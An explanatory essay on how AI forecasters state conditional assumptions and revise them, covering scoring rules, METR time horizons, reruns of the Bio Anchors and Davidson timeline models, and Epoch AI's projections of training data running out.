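# How AI forecasters state their assumptions and revise when those assumptions fail

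## How a forecast depends on its assumptions

AI forecasting assigns dates or probabilities to future developments in artificial intelligence, such as the year an AI system will be able to do a month of a programmer's work or the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe before 2100. Researchers, AI companies and amateurs on public forecasting platforms all make these forecasts, with methods that range from building mathematical models to entering a single number in a web form. Every forecast depends on other future events. AI companies have to keep buying chips and finding training data, and governments have to let them continue. When one of these conditions fails, some forecasts become useless and others need only a small correction, depending largely on how the forecaster stated the condition.

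An unconditional forecast is a probability or date for an event that accounts for every way other events might go. A conditional forecast is a probability or date that assumes a stated condition holds. Economists have long used both. *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues, 2024) defines a conditional forecast as a projection of some variables given the future paths of others, such as output given a path for the central bank's interest rate. Climate scientists call a conditional forecast a "projection". In the World Bank's glossary, a projection depends on assumptions that may or may not come true. According to *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely".

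Many AI forecasts fit neither definition cleanly. They depend on a background assumption, which is a condition that the forecaster gives no probability and may never mention.

### One milestone, two branches

Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that the computing power used to train AI keeps growing at its present rate until 2030. If it does, the forecaster gives some milestone a 50% chance of arriving by then; if it does not, 20%. The law of total probability combines the two branches, weighting each by its own chance (the vertical bar means "given"):

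P(milestone) = P(growth) × P(milestone | growth) + P(no growth) × P(milestone | no growth)

= 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41

So the unconditional forecast is 41%. If growth then stops, the forecaster switches to 20%, the forecast already made for that case.

If the forecaster had published only the 50%, a reader who took it for an unconditional forecast would be nine points too high. A reader who understood that it assumes growth still could not calculate the unconditional 41%, which also requires the other two numbers. Even someone who also knew the 70% could only place the unconditional probability between 35% (if the milestone is impossible without growth) and 65% (if it is certain without growth). If growth stopped, the reader would have no forecast, because the 50% applied only if growth continued. The forecaster could also truthfully say that the 50% had not been refuted.

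Publishing only the 41% can also hide disagreement between forecasters. A forecaster who thinks computing power is irrelevant would give 41% whether or not its growth continues. One who thinks the outcome depends almost entirely on computing power might give 56% if growth continues and 6% if it stops, which also combine to 41%. If growth stopped, the two forecasters would be 35 points apart. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts from thousands of people, gave this as a reason for adding paired conditional questions. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) used the example of whether the market value of Google's parent company would fall below $1 trillion. The crowd put the probability at 56% if Microsoft's Bing won 5% of the search market and 44% if it did not.

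Working through the branches can also change the forecaster's mind. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who starts by giving an event a 10% chance, then estimates its chance under each answer to a related question and finds that the combined estimate is 13%. Molly considers the mismatch useful because a question that changes the estimate is informative. The same arithmetic can be used to test AI forecasters. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) presents sets of linked questions about the probability of one event, first alone, then assuming a second event happens, and then assuming it does not. If the answers are inconsistent, at least one must be wrong, and this can be detected before the outcomes are known.

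### Compute, algorithms and time horizon

Forecasts of AI progress depend on a few quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, which lets developers get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a company that doubles its training compute over a year raises its effective compute about sevenfold.

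The most common yardstick on the output side is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then has an AI attempt them all and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's 50% horizon at 4 minutes and GPT-5's at a little over two hours. The horizon measures how hard a task the AI can do, not how long it can run unattended. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can do a day of an employee's work, because METR's tasks are self-contained, mostly graded by machine, and timed on people who are new to them.

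From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, while the computing power behind the models also grew exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues asked how slower growth in compute would affect the horizon. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute that companies spend on experiments. Because both trends had been steady, the model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. They then applied OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years.

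Both dates are conditional forecasts with a clearly stated condition, which most forecasts lack. But Whitfill and colleagues assign no probability to either path of compute and call the exercise mainly illustrative. A reader who wants one unconditional date would have to assign those probabilities.

### Ways for an assumption to fail

The simplest failure is an input with the wrong value. An input is a quantity that the forecaster enters into a model, here the yearly growth of compute. If compute grows half as fast as expected, the forecaster corrects the number and recalculates, and the predicted doubling time of the horizon changes from seven months to fourteen.

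A driver missing from the model is harder to fix than a wrong growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck in research on algorithms. This rules out what they call a software-only singularity, a loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms without needing more chips, and they say the model holds only until such a loop begins. Their compute figures also leave out inference, the computation spent on running a finished model. If either the loop or inference turned out to raise the horizon, correcting the growth rate of compute would not fix the forecast, because the equations have no term for either.

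The measure that a forecast relies on can stop working even when events go much as expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. In February a new model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12. By early March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. Measurement was already uncertain. METR's suite had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR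 needs both tasks that a model solves and tasks that it fails to estimate its ability. When no failed tasks are left, the benchmark is saturated, and choices of method start to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that capping task length at eight hours lowered 50% horizons by 10–15%.

In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Their update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). New tasks make measurement reliable again, but anyone who scores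 a January forecast against them mixes AI progress with the effect of changing the test. Cotra also worried that a month-long software project may really be a bundle of shorter ones, in which case a "one-month horizon" might stop meaning much even with perfect tasks.

A benchmark can also stop being useful when its test material gets into models' training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, in August 2024, and it became a standard figure in announcements of new models. In February 2026 the company dropped it because it was increasingly contaminated, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a successor. A question about when some model will score 95% on it can still be answered, but the answer no longer gives the asker the information they wanted. Metaculus warns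 its question writers that many questions rest on an unstated assumption that a data source will keep its method.

A forecast that extends a trend past the range its instrument can measure depends on the trend continuing. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) drops models with time horizons above 16 hours from its data, then extends the fitted line to a working year of 2,000 hours, 125 times the cut-off. It states that its dates hold if the trend continues, and that its ranges reflect variation between models but not uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. Economists know the general problem, and Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which forecasters who ignored uncertainty about the conditions their forecasts depended on produced ranges that were too narrow.

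A condition may also come true earlier than expected. On the long-run trend that Cotra started from, the step from five hours to 12 should have taken more than eight months, but the two models came out two and a half months apart. The confidence interval leaves the size of the jump uncertain. If the estimates are right, though, a forecaster who had predicted that companies would reorganise their software teams within two years of a 12-hour horizon could keep that prediction and count the two years from the earlier date. If the prediction had instead been for August 2028, the date would have to change, even though nothing in the reasoning had gone wrong. AI 2027, a scenario that gives dates for its events, has had its dates revised several times.

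Last, the condition may never occur. One of the first pairs that Metaculus suggested asked whether the Democrats would win the 2024 presidential election if the United States defaulted on its debt by 2024. The United States did not default, so there is no way to check whether the forecasts for that branch were any good.

### Scores, and questions without one

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

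In the milestone example, if growth stops and the milestone doesn't arrive, the 20% forecast scores 0.2² = 0.04 and the unconditional 41% forecast scores 0.41², or about 0.17. If growth stops but the milestone still arrives, they score 0.64 and about 0.35. The 50% forecast isn't scored in either case because growth stopped.

The Brier score is "proper", which means that forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance and reports 20% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Rounding down to zero would raise that to 0.20, and hedging at 50% would raise it to 0.25.

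Conditional forecasts use more information and score better on average, but not by much in this example. If all the forecaster's probabilities are right, the pair of conditional forecasts has an expected score of 0.223, compared with 0.242 for the single 41% forecast. The stronger reason to publish the pair is that it leaves the reader with a usable number after growth stops.

A conditional question is void if its condition does not occur, and it gets no score because there is no outcome to put into the scoring formula. The event may still have happened, but not in the circumstances the forecast was about. Metaculus gives the example of a pair of questions, one asking whether it will rain tomorrow if it rains today, and the other asking whether it will rain tomorrow if it does not rain today. If it rains today, the second question is annulled, and tomorrow's weather settles only the first.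 Conditional markets, where people bet on such questions, also lack an outcome when the condition does not occur.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes a forecast's correctness for conditions that can occur from its correctness for those that cannot. If a forecaster thinks a condition has a 1% chance of occurring, their expected penalty for a careless forecast under that condition is a hundredth of the usual penalty. This matters for AI because most people expect some of the most interesting conditions, such as a treaty or a war over chip factories, not to happen.

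Boeken and colleagues also treat forecasts that alter their own outcome. Suppose officials respond to a forecast of many Covid-19 cases by imposing distancing, which keeps cases low, but respond to a reassuring forecast by doing nothing, and cases soar. No unconditional forecast can then be right, but a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it can be. This works as long as the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision. Such forecasts are harder to score because they influence whether officials impose distancing, and only the prediction for the option officials choose can be scored. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard proper scoring rules, including the Brier score, do not in general reward the correct forecast in such settings.

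### Input error and model error

A forecast can fail through input error, which is a wrong value fed into the model, or model error, which is a wrong link between the inputs and the outcome. A bad score does not show which occurred. The two are easy to tell apart in the work of Whitfill and colleagues, where OpenAI's spending projection is the input and the proportional link between compute and horizon is the model. They checked the link on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share their algorithms. A single slope fitted the data well (an R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the line flattened for the largest models, and they do not consider the evidence decisive. They also put their forecasting model online so that anyone can enter a different path for compute.

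An old forecast can be rerun by recalculating it with its original model and the inputs that were later observed. Analysts have done this for Bio Anchors, Cotra's 2020 model of when transformative AI might arrive. Any remaining gap between the rerun and reality comes from model error or measurement noise.

The two errors can offset each other, which makes both harder to notice. Suppose a forecaster predicts that compute will stay on trend and the horizon will double every seven months. Compute then grows at half the expected rate, and the horizon doubles every ten months, so the forecast is off by only three months. Rerunning the forecast with the actual compute growth gives a doubling time of fourteen months, which is off by four, so correcting the input alone would have made the forecast worse. The forecaster expected too much compute but also overestimated how much its growth mattered,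 and the second error offset most of the first.

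## Quantitative timeline models rerun with observed inputs

### How Bio Anchors reached the 2050s

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a large share of the work on AI safety, asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. Her report, which forecasters usually call Bio Anchors, is about "transformative" AI, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Scott Alexander reviewed the report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

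Cotra treated computation as the main bottleneck to AI progress. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, this lets a forecaster measure training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The model estimates the year when some project can first afford the FLOP that a transformative AI would need.

Nobody knew how much that was, so Cotra took several estimates from biology. The lowest is the computation one human brain performs while growing up, and the highest is all the computation animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. Another uses the size of the human genome. The remaining three estimate the computation needed to train a neural network that matches the computing capacity of an adult brain, if the AI needs a planning horizon of seconds, weeks or years. Cotra spread 90% of her weight over these "anchors" and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much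 too low. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, with about 10²³ FLOP. Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) puts the remaining gap at about twelve orders of magnitude.

Three inputs determine how fast projects cover that distance. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She had spending on the largest training run reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of US GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. After 2025, then, effective compute grows each year by about

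1.32 (price) × 1.41 (spending) × 1.30 (algorithms) = 2.4

At 2.4x a year, twelve orders of magnitude take a little under 32 years. The full model has faster growth before 2025 and ceilings later on, so this is only a rough check, but it lands almost exactly on Cotra's median. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. (Later writers give the median as anything from 2050 to 2053.)

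Cotra stated what her result depended on, in a passage that Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). She writes that the model estimates the probability that some project could afford the computation for transformative AI, rather than directly estimating the probability of transformative AI. The forecast is conditional, because it assumes that algorithms, spending and prices follow a "business-as-usual" trajectory. She expected the probability to be too high for the near term, when data sets, testing or regulation might hold a project back, and too low for the 2070s, because by then someone would probably have found a different route. She still thought readers could take the model's output as a rough central estimate of when transformative AI would arrive, and the 2050s became the headline. She also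 published aggressive and conservative versions, which assumed faster or slower change in algorithms, prices and spending, and her range of plausible medians ran from about 2040 to about 2080. Readers could also adjust the model themselves, and five years later somebody put new numbers into its successor.

### The input Cotra had studied least

Cotra wrote in the report, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components.

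Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, and recorded the computation this took. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. A trend fitted to all six showed the required computation halving every 16 months. Cotra knew of one other systematic attempt to measure such progress, a 2013 paper by Katja Grace, but it mostly predated deep learning and Cotra did not examine it in detail. A colleague who knew the paper told her its results suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

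She then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, because she thought researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not yet for the cost of training a transformative AI. She also thought progress might have to come separately in vision, language and motor control. She saw "massive room for judgment" here and said many readers would want to change her numbers.

The image-classifier study's halving time of 16 months is a gain of about 1.7x a year, which Cotra adjusted down to about 1.3x. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, later estimated the actual rate at about 3x. On a logarithmic scale, which suits compounding growth, roughly two thirds of the gap between 1.3x and 3x came from the study and one third from Cotra's adjustment. If Cotra had used 1.7x, the arithmetic above would have given about 2044.

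Alexander attributes the low figure to the choice of task, matching a 2012 image classifier, which was easy by 2019. Later research found that algorithms appear to improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the easiest improvements.

The 3x figure is also an estimate, and a less certain one than a count of chips. If the developers with the best algorithms also tend to use the most computation, or the least, a statistical fit will attribute some of the effect to the wrong cause. Some improvements also work for one family of models but not the next. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimate of 3.5x is close to Epoch AI's, but this input is "observed" in a weaker sense than spending is.

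### What Davidson's model added

In Bio Anchors, the inputs to AI development grow at rates the forecaster sets, however capable AI becomes. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, changed this in his 2023 takeoff model. He derived the training requirement much as Cotra did, but also modelled how automating AI research would bring the date forward (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025).

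Davidson split the economy, including AI research, into many tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. A task counts as automatable if organisations could profitably hand it to AI and could make the necessary adjustments within a year. His target is full automation, meaning AI that can do all the tasks. In the default settings, this takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. On his central estimates, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes a hundredfold increase in effective compute, and reaching 100% takes a further ten-thousandfold increase.

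In the model, two feedback loops start as AI automates more tasks. AI systems do part of the research on chips and algorithms, so both improve faster. And once AI can do about 6% of all economic tasks, or 20% of those in AI research, investors "wake up" to how much money is at stake and invest heavily. Progress therefore starts on trend and accelerates sharply near the end. According to Alexander, the new term moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

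### Crox's rerun, one change at a time

In 2025 John Crox put newer numbers into Davidson's model. He made two changes to the default run of the online version, which reaches full automation in about 2040.

Crox first changed the growth rates of the inputs. Epoch AI had found that the physical computation used to train leading models was growing 4 to 5 times a year and that algorithms were becoming about 3 times as efficient each year, so effective compute was growing about 12x a year. Davidson's settings gave effective compute growth of about 2.5x a year. The online model has no field for algorithmic progress itself. Users instead enter the growth in research inputs, and each doubling of those inputs is assumed to yield 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox therefore set research inputs to grow 2.4x a year, because 2.4 to the power of 1.25 is about 3.

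Crox's second change was to lower the effective compute required for full automation. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he put their effective compute at around 10²⁷ FLOP. In Davidson's model, automating all the tasks takes a little over five orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 2.5% of them. Full automation would therefore need about 2 × 10³² FLOP, which is 5,000 times less than the original setting.

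Crox gave the resulting date for each change alone and for the two together:

| Effective compute needed for full automation | Growth as in the original model (about 2.5x a year) | Growth as Epoch AI measured it (about 12x a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP (Davidson) | 2040 | late 2034 |
| 2 × 10³² FLOP (Crox) | 2032 | late 2028 |

Only the shift from 2040 to late 2034 comes strictly from rerunning the old model with new measurements. The further six years come from Crox's estimate of how much research AI could already do, which he admits is hard to ground empirically. He points to tests by METR in which AI systems of 2024 matched researchers who had about four hours for a machine-learning problem, though people did better than the AI systems when given more time. He also checks his estimate against what AI researchers might pay for such tools. From this he settles on a range of 1% to 10%,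 with a central value of 2.5%. He warns that a true value of 0.25% or 15% would shift the dates substantially.

Crox's headline date of about 2030 is the mean of three scenarios he wrote outside the online model. If training runs kept growing at the current pace, each would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by around 2030, which he thought unlikely unless AGI (AI able to do all cognitive tasks) looked very close. He therefore slowed the growth of compute and algorithms by hand in a spreadsheet. Full automation comes in 2027–28 in the central scenario, 2026 in the aggressive one and about 2035 in the conservative one.

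### Two sets of growth rates

Alexander's retrospective relies on Crox's work but explains the shift in dates differently. He gives the growth of effective compute as 3.6x a year in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts and 10.7x in Epoch AI's data. With Epoch AI's numbers, he writes, Davidson's model puts AGI in 2030, so "it's no mystery" why the old dates were off. But when Crox updated only the growth rates to Epoch AI's, the result was late 2034. Alexander credits the measured inputs with a shift that also depended on the new, much lower requirement.

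His growth rates differ from Crox's as well. The time needed to cover a given distance is the number of orders of magnitude divided by the base-10 logarithm of yearly growth. For ten orders of magnitude:

- at 2.5x a year (Crox's figure for Davidson's model), 10 / 0.398 = 25.1 years
- at 3.6x (Alexander's figure for both models), 10 / 0.556 = 18.0 years
- at 10.7x (Alexander's observed figure), 10 / 1.029 = 9.7 years
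- at 12x (Crox's observed figure), 10 / 1.079 = 9.3 years

The two observed figures are close enough that it hardly matters which one a forecaster uses. Both are based on algorithmic progress of 3x a year, and they differ only in the growth of physical compute, which is 3.6x in one and a little over 4x in the other. The seven-year gap between the forecast figures does matter.

Here the original models support Crox. Davidson's default settings have world output growing 3% a year, the share of it spent on computing chips growing 19%, and the share of those chips used for AI training growing 55%. Together, these make physical compute grow about 1.9x a year. Research inputs grow at 18% plus the rate of population growth, which makes algorithms about 1.24x better each year. Multiplying the two gives a little under 2.4x, and slow gains in hardware bring it to roughly 2.5x. Growth slows in about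 2029, when the share of chips used for training reaches its cap of 10%. After that, physical compute grows only about 25% a year until the feedback loops speed it up.

Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also multiply to 2.4x a year. At a steady 3.6x a year, her twelve orders of magnitude would have taken under 22 years, and her median would have been about 2041, more than a decade before her best guess. The 3.6x probably comes from her assumptions for the early 2020s, when she expected spending to grow fastest.

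The choice of baseline also changes how much of the error comes from each input. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices but "got killed on algorithmic progress". That is right on his figures. A forecast of 3.6x total growth, with 1.3x from algorithms, leaves 2.8x for physical compute, which grew 3.6x, so algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. Davidson's actual settings had physical compute growing about 2x a year, but it grew about 4x. On those settings, algorithms account for only a little over half of the error, and physical compute for nearly as much.

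### The critics and how their objections have held up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research on AI risk, criticized Bio Anchors in a dialogue he wrote in 2021. He argued that the first AI to succeed might come from a method nobody yet knew, in which case even a careful estimate of what it takes to train a brain-sized neural network would be irrelevant. He compared Bio Anchors to a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which also compared computers with brains and wrongly predicted human-level AI by about 2010.

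In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that the report never assumed modern deep learning would be the route. If one expensive path becomes affordable in some year, someone will probably have taken that path or a cheaper one by then. On this reading, the model gives a soft upper bound, and a new method could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky objected that an upper bound holds only if the expensive path works at all, which he doubted. He expected a scaled-up GPT to level off not far beyond GPT-3, behaving "like GPT-4 would, but not much better".

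Scaled-up language models have gone far beyond that. GPT-4 had a time horizon of four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 has one of about 12 hours. This is an imperfect test of Yudkowsky's claim, which was about the exact GPT architecture and the training methods of 2021. Around 2024, developers began training models to reason at length before answering, which uses more computation per reply. Alexander sees a kink in the time-horizon trend at that point but doesn't count reasoning as the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. Bio Anchors has no term for reasoning, though. If reasoning brought AGI forward, a rerun that updates only training compute and algorithms would miss the effect or attribute it to algorithms.

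Yudkowsky also cited Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median fitted the rule perfectly, and he wondered which adjustable parameters had allowed this. Karnofsky replied that using the model did not commit anyone to a particular date. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had read the same report and arrived at 15 years or less. This range answers the charge that the model always gives thirty years, but it supports Yudkowsky's underlying suspicion that much of the answer comes from the user.

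Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and on present evidence his timing was closer. Alexander reads him as arguing that either deep learning would succeed early or people would find something better before the 2050s, and the first seems to be happening. But Cotra gave the better account of the mechanism, since anyone who expected deep learning to progress slowly and another paradigm to bring the breakthrough would have been surprised by how AI actually advanced.

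The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole report depended on one assumption, that Moore's Law would continue. If computing power keeps getting cheaper for long enough, it will eventually meet any requirement, however absurd. Alexander replied that every forecast rests on such background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is useful because it turns them into a date. He has a point, but assuming that chip prices will keep falling for thirty years is riskier than assuming that no meteor will hit. Spending grew and algorithms improved so fast that the long-run future of Moore's Law stopped mattering much.

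Nostalgebraist added briefly that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers and deserved even less trust than the rest. Alexander concedes that this forecast was "where all the action was". By contrast, the anchors that drew the most ridicule made little difference. The highest and lowest nearly cancel out, and keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely moves the date. The answer was therefore insensitive to the extremes, but the middle anchor could still be wrong.

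Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model's output was too narrow. Cotra had given the training requirement a wide distribution but entered the price of computation and the rate of algorithmic progress as single values. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed.

If Cotra had given a one-in-three chance to effective compute growing 12x a year, her median requirement, twelve orders of magnitude away, would be met in about 2031 in that case. Since the requirement had a 50% chance of being at or below the median, that case alone would contribute about 17 percentage points to the probability of meeting it by 2031. Her published probability for that year was 10% in total. Her central date would still have been too late, but readers would have had more warning that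 it might be.

### Cotra's own revisions

By 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra had shortened her median from the 2050s to 2040. She said the changes came mostly from "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than from events in the world. None of her roughly five changes was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the input that later turned out to be furthest off.

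A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure may have largely fixed a respectable date in advance, and that if the algorithmic input had been right, some other input would have shifted to compensate. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom with that input, because only one study of the kind existed. The commenter answered that her 2022 changes showed how much freedom she had with the other inputs. Neither can prove the point, because people who discuss timelines with one another will tend to shift their estimates in the same direction whether they are following evidence or fashion.

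In January 2026 Cotra scored predictions she had made for 2025 and reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Part of the error may have come from the starting figure, which the survey's organisers had supplied. A friend of hers put it at $6.4 billion. Her growth rate would then have given about $24 billion, still too low but much closer.

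In the same post, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. Other forecasters told her this was a bit high. After the jump in time horizons in February, she wrote that 10% seemed about right again and that, for the first time, she had no solid trend to extrapolate that would rule it out.

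Her later dates are for different events, so they don't update the earlier dates of 2052 and 2040. She argued in another Planned Obsolescence post that when a milestone is only a few years away, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She proposed distinguishing "adequacy", when AIs could make some progress in a field without humans, from "parity", when losing its AIs would hurt a field more than losing its people, and "supremacy", when people would only hinder the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives her medians as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she called it more likely than not that AI systems could sustain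 and reproduce themselves without human help within ten years. Lee's median was 50 years.

Her most recent statement came in November 2026, after METR had investigated how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up its research. Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company said it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already met it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This forecast is also conditional, and she doesn't present it as her median. It relies on measured research speed rather than on an estimate of what it takes to train a model comparable to a human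 brain.

### Whether a date of 2030 vindicates the model

Alexander finds the rerun encouraging. He argues that, with two inputs corrected, a model from 2020 gives a forecast that would have looked prescient six years later. His evidence for the corrected date is that it "matches the current vibes".

Opinion has moved since he wrote that. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November 2026 that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Davidson (2026) also updated strongly towards shorter timelines in *Updates from METR report*. A rerun that matched current opinion early in the year was therefore about three years later than current opinion by the end of it, though its numbers had not changed. Agreement between forecasts is weak evidence anyway when the forecasters read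 one another and extrapolate the same compute trends. Climate scientists can compare a rerun of an old model with measured temperatures, but the AI these models forecast has not arrived yet, so there is no arrival date to compare them with.

The corrected date also still depends largely on forecast growth. Alexander's 10.7x comes from data for 2020 to 2025, and five years at that rate cover 5.1 of the twelve orders of magnitude in Bio Anchors. If growth then fell back to Cotra's 2.4x, the remaining 6.9 would take another 18 years and the date would be 2043. If 10.7x continued throughout, the date would be 2031. So measured inputs explain about nine of the 21 years between 2052 and 2031, and the other twelve depend on growth continuing at 10.7x. Crox expected growth to slow. In his central scenario, the yearly growth of physical compute falls from about 4x to 2.5x by the early 2030s.

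Some of the updated model's implications for the years before full automation can already be checked. Crox expected the revenue of leading AI companies to rise 3 to 10 times in 2025. On the figures Cotra used, it rose 4.8 to 6.8 times, depending on the baseline. This was within Crox's range, but the range was so wide that it also included Cotra's own forecast, which she said she had "completely bombed".

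His central scenario was less accurate about the speed of research. In it, AI helps substantially in 2026 and 2027, but overall progress barely speeds up until 2028, when it accelerates steeply once AI can do more than 80% of AI research. Lifland and colleagues report that in November 2026 METR estimated Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The estimate covers only one company, but if it is roughly right, the feedback loop that Davidson added to Cotra's model exists and has started well ahead of Crox's central schedule. Entering a higher growth rate for compute would not fix this error, which lies in how the model links the share of research that AI can do to the speed of progress.

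## Projections of training data and computing power

Cotra's "business-as-usual" condition covered chips and training data, and Epoch AI has projected how long the supply of each can keep up with demand. These projections give the year in which a resource runs short, or the largest training run it allows, rather than a date for human-level AI. Some of those years have passed, so readers can see what went wrong.

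### The 2022 forecast that text would run out

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a very large collection of human writing. A token is a fragment of text that averages about 0.8 of an English word. By 2022 these collections were growing much faster than people were writing new text. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated for Epoch AI when demand for text would catch up with the existing stock.

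Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for training data in two ways. First, they extended the past growth of training sets, though they thought this would probably mislead on its own because an abnormally large rise in computing power had driven that growth. Second, they took Epoch AI's projection of computing power and used the Chinchilla scaling laws to calculate how much text would make the best use of that training compute. For supply, they estimated the total stock of English text and of images in each future year, with a separate estimate for "high-quality" text, the kind that developers commonly used for large language models.

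The medians and 90% intervals for the year of exhaustion were:

| Stock | If training sets keep growing as before | If training sets follow projected compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062) | 2038 (2032–2049) |

The two methods give dates years apart for low-quality text and images but similar dates for high-quality text, because so little of it was left that any plausible growth would use it up quickly. The narrow interval of about two years covers only uncertainty within the model. Villalobos and colleagues called the chance that the model itself was wrong "very high".

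The forecasters stated their assumptions at the top of the page. All their conclusions assumed that current trends in the use and production of data would continue, with no major innovations in data efficiency. They called these assumptions "unrealistic". They also polled some of Epoch AI's staff on a broader question, and the average answer was a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

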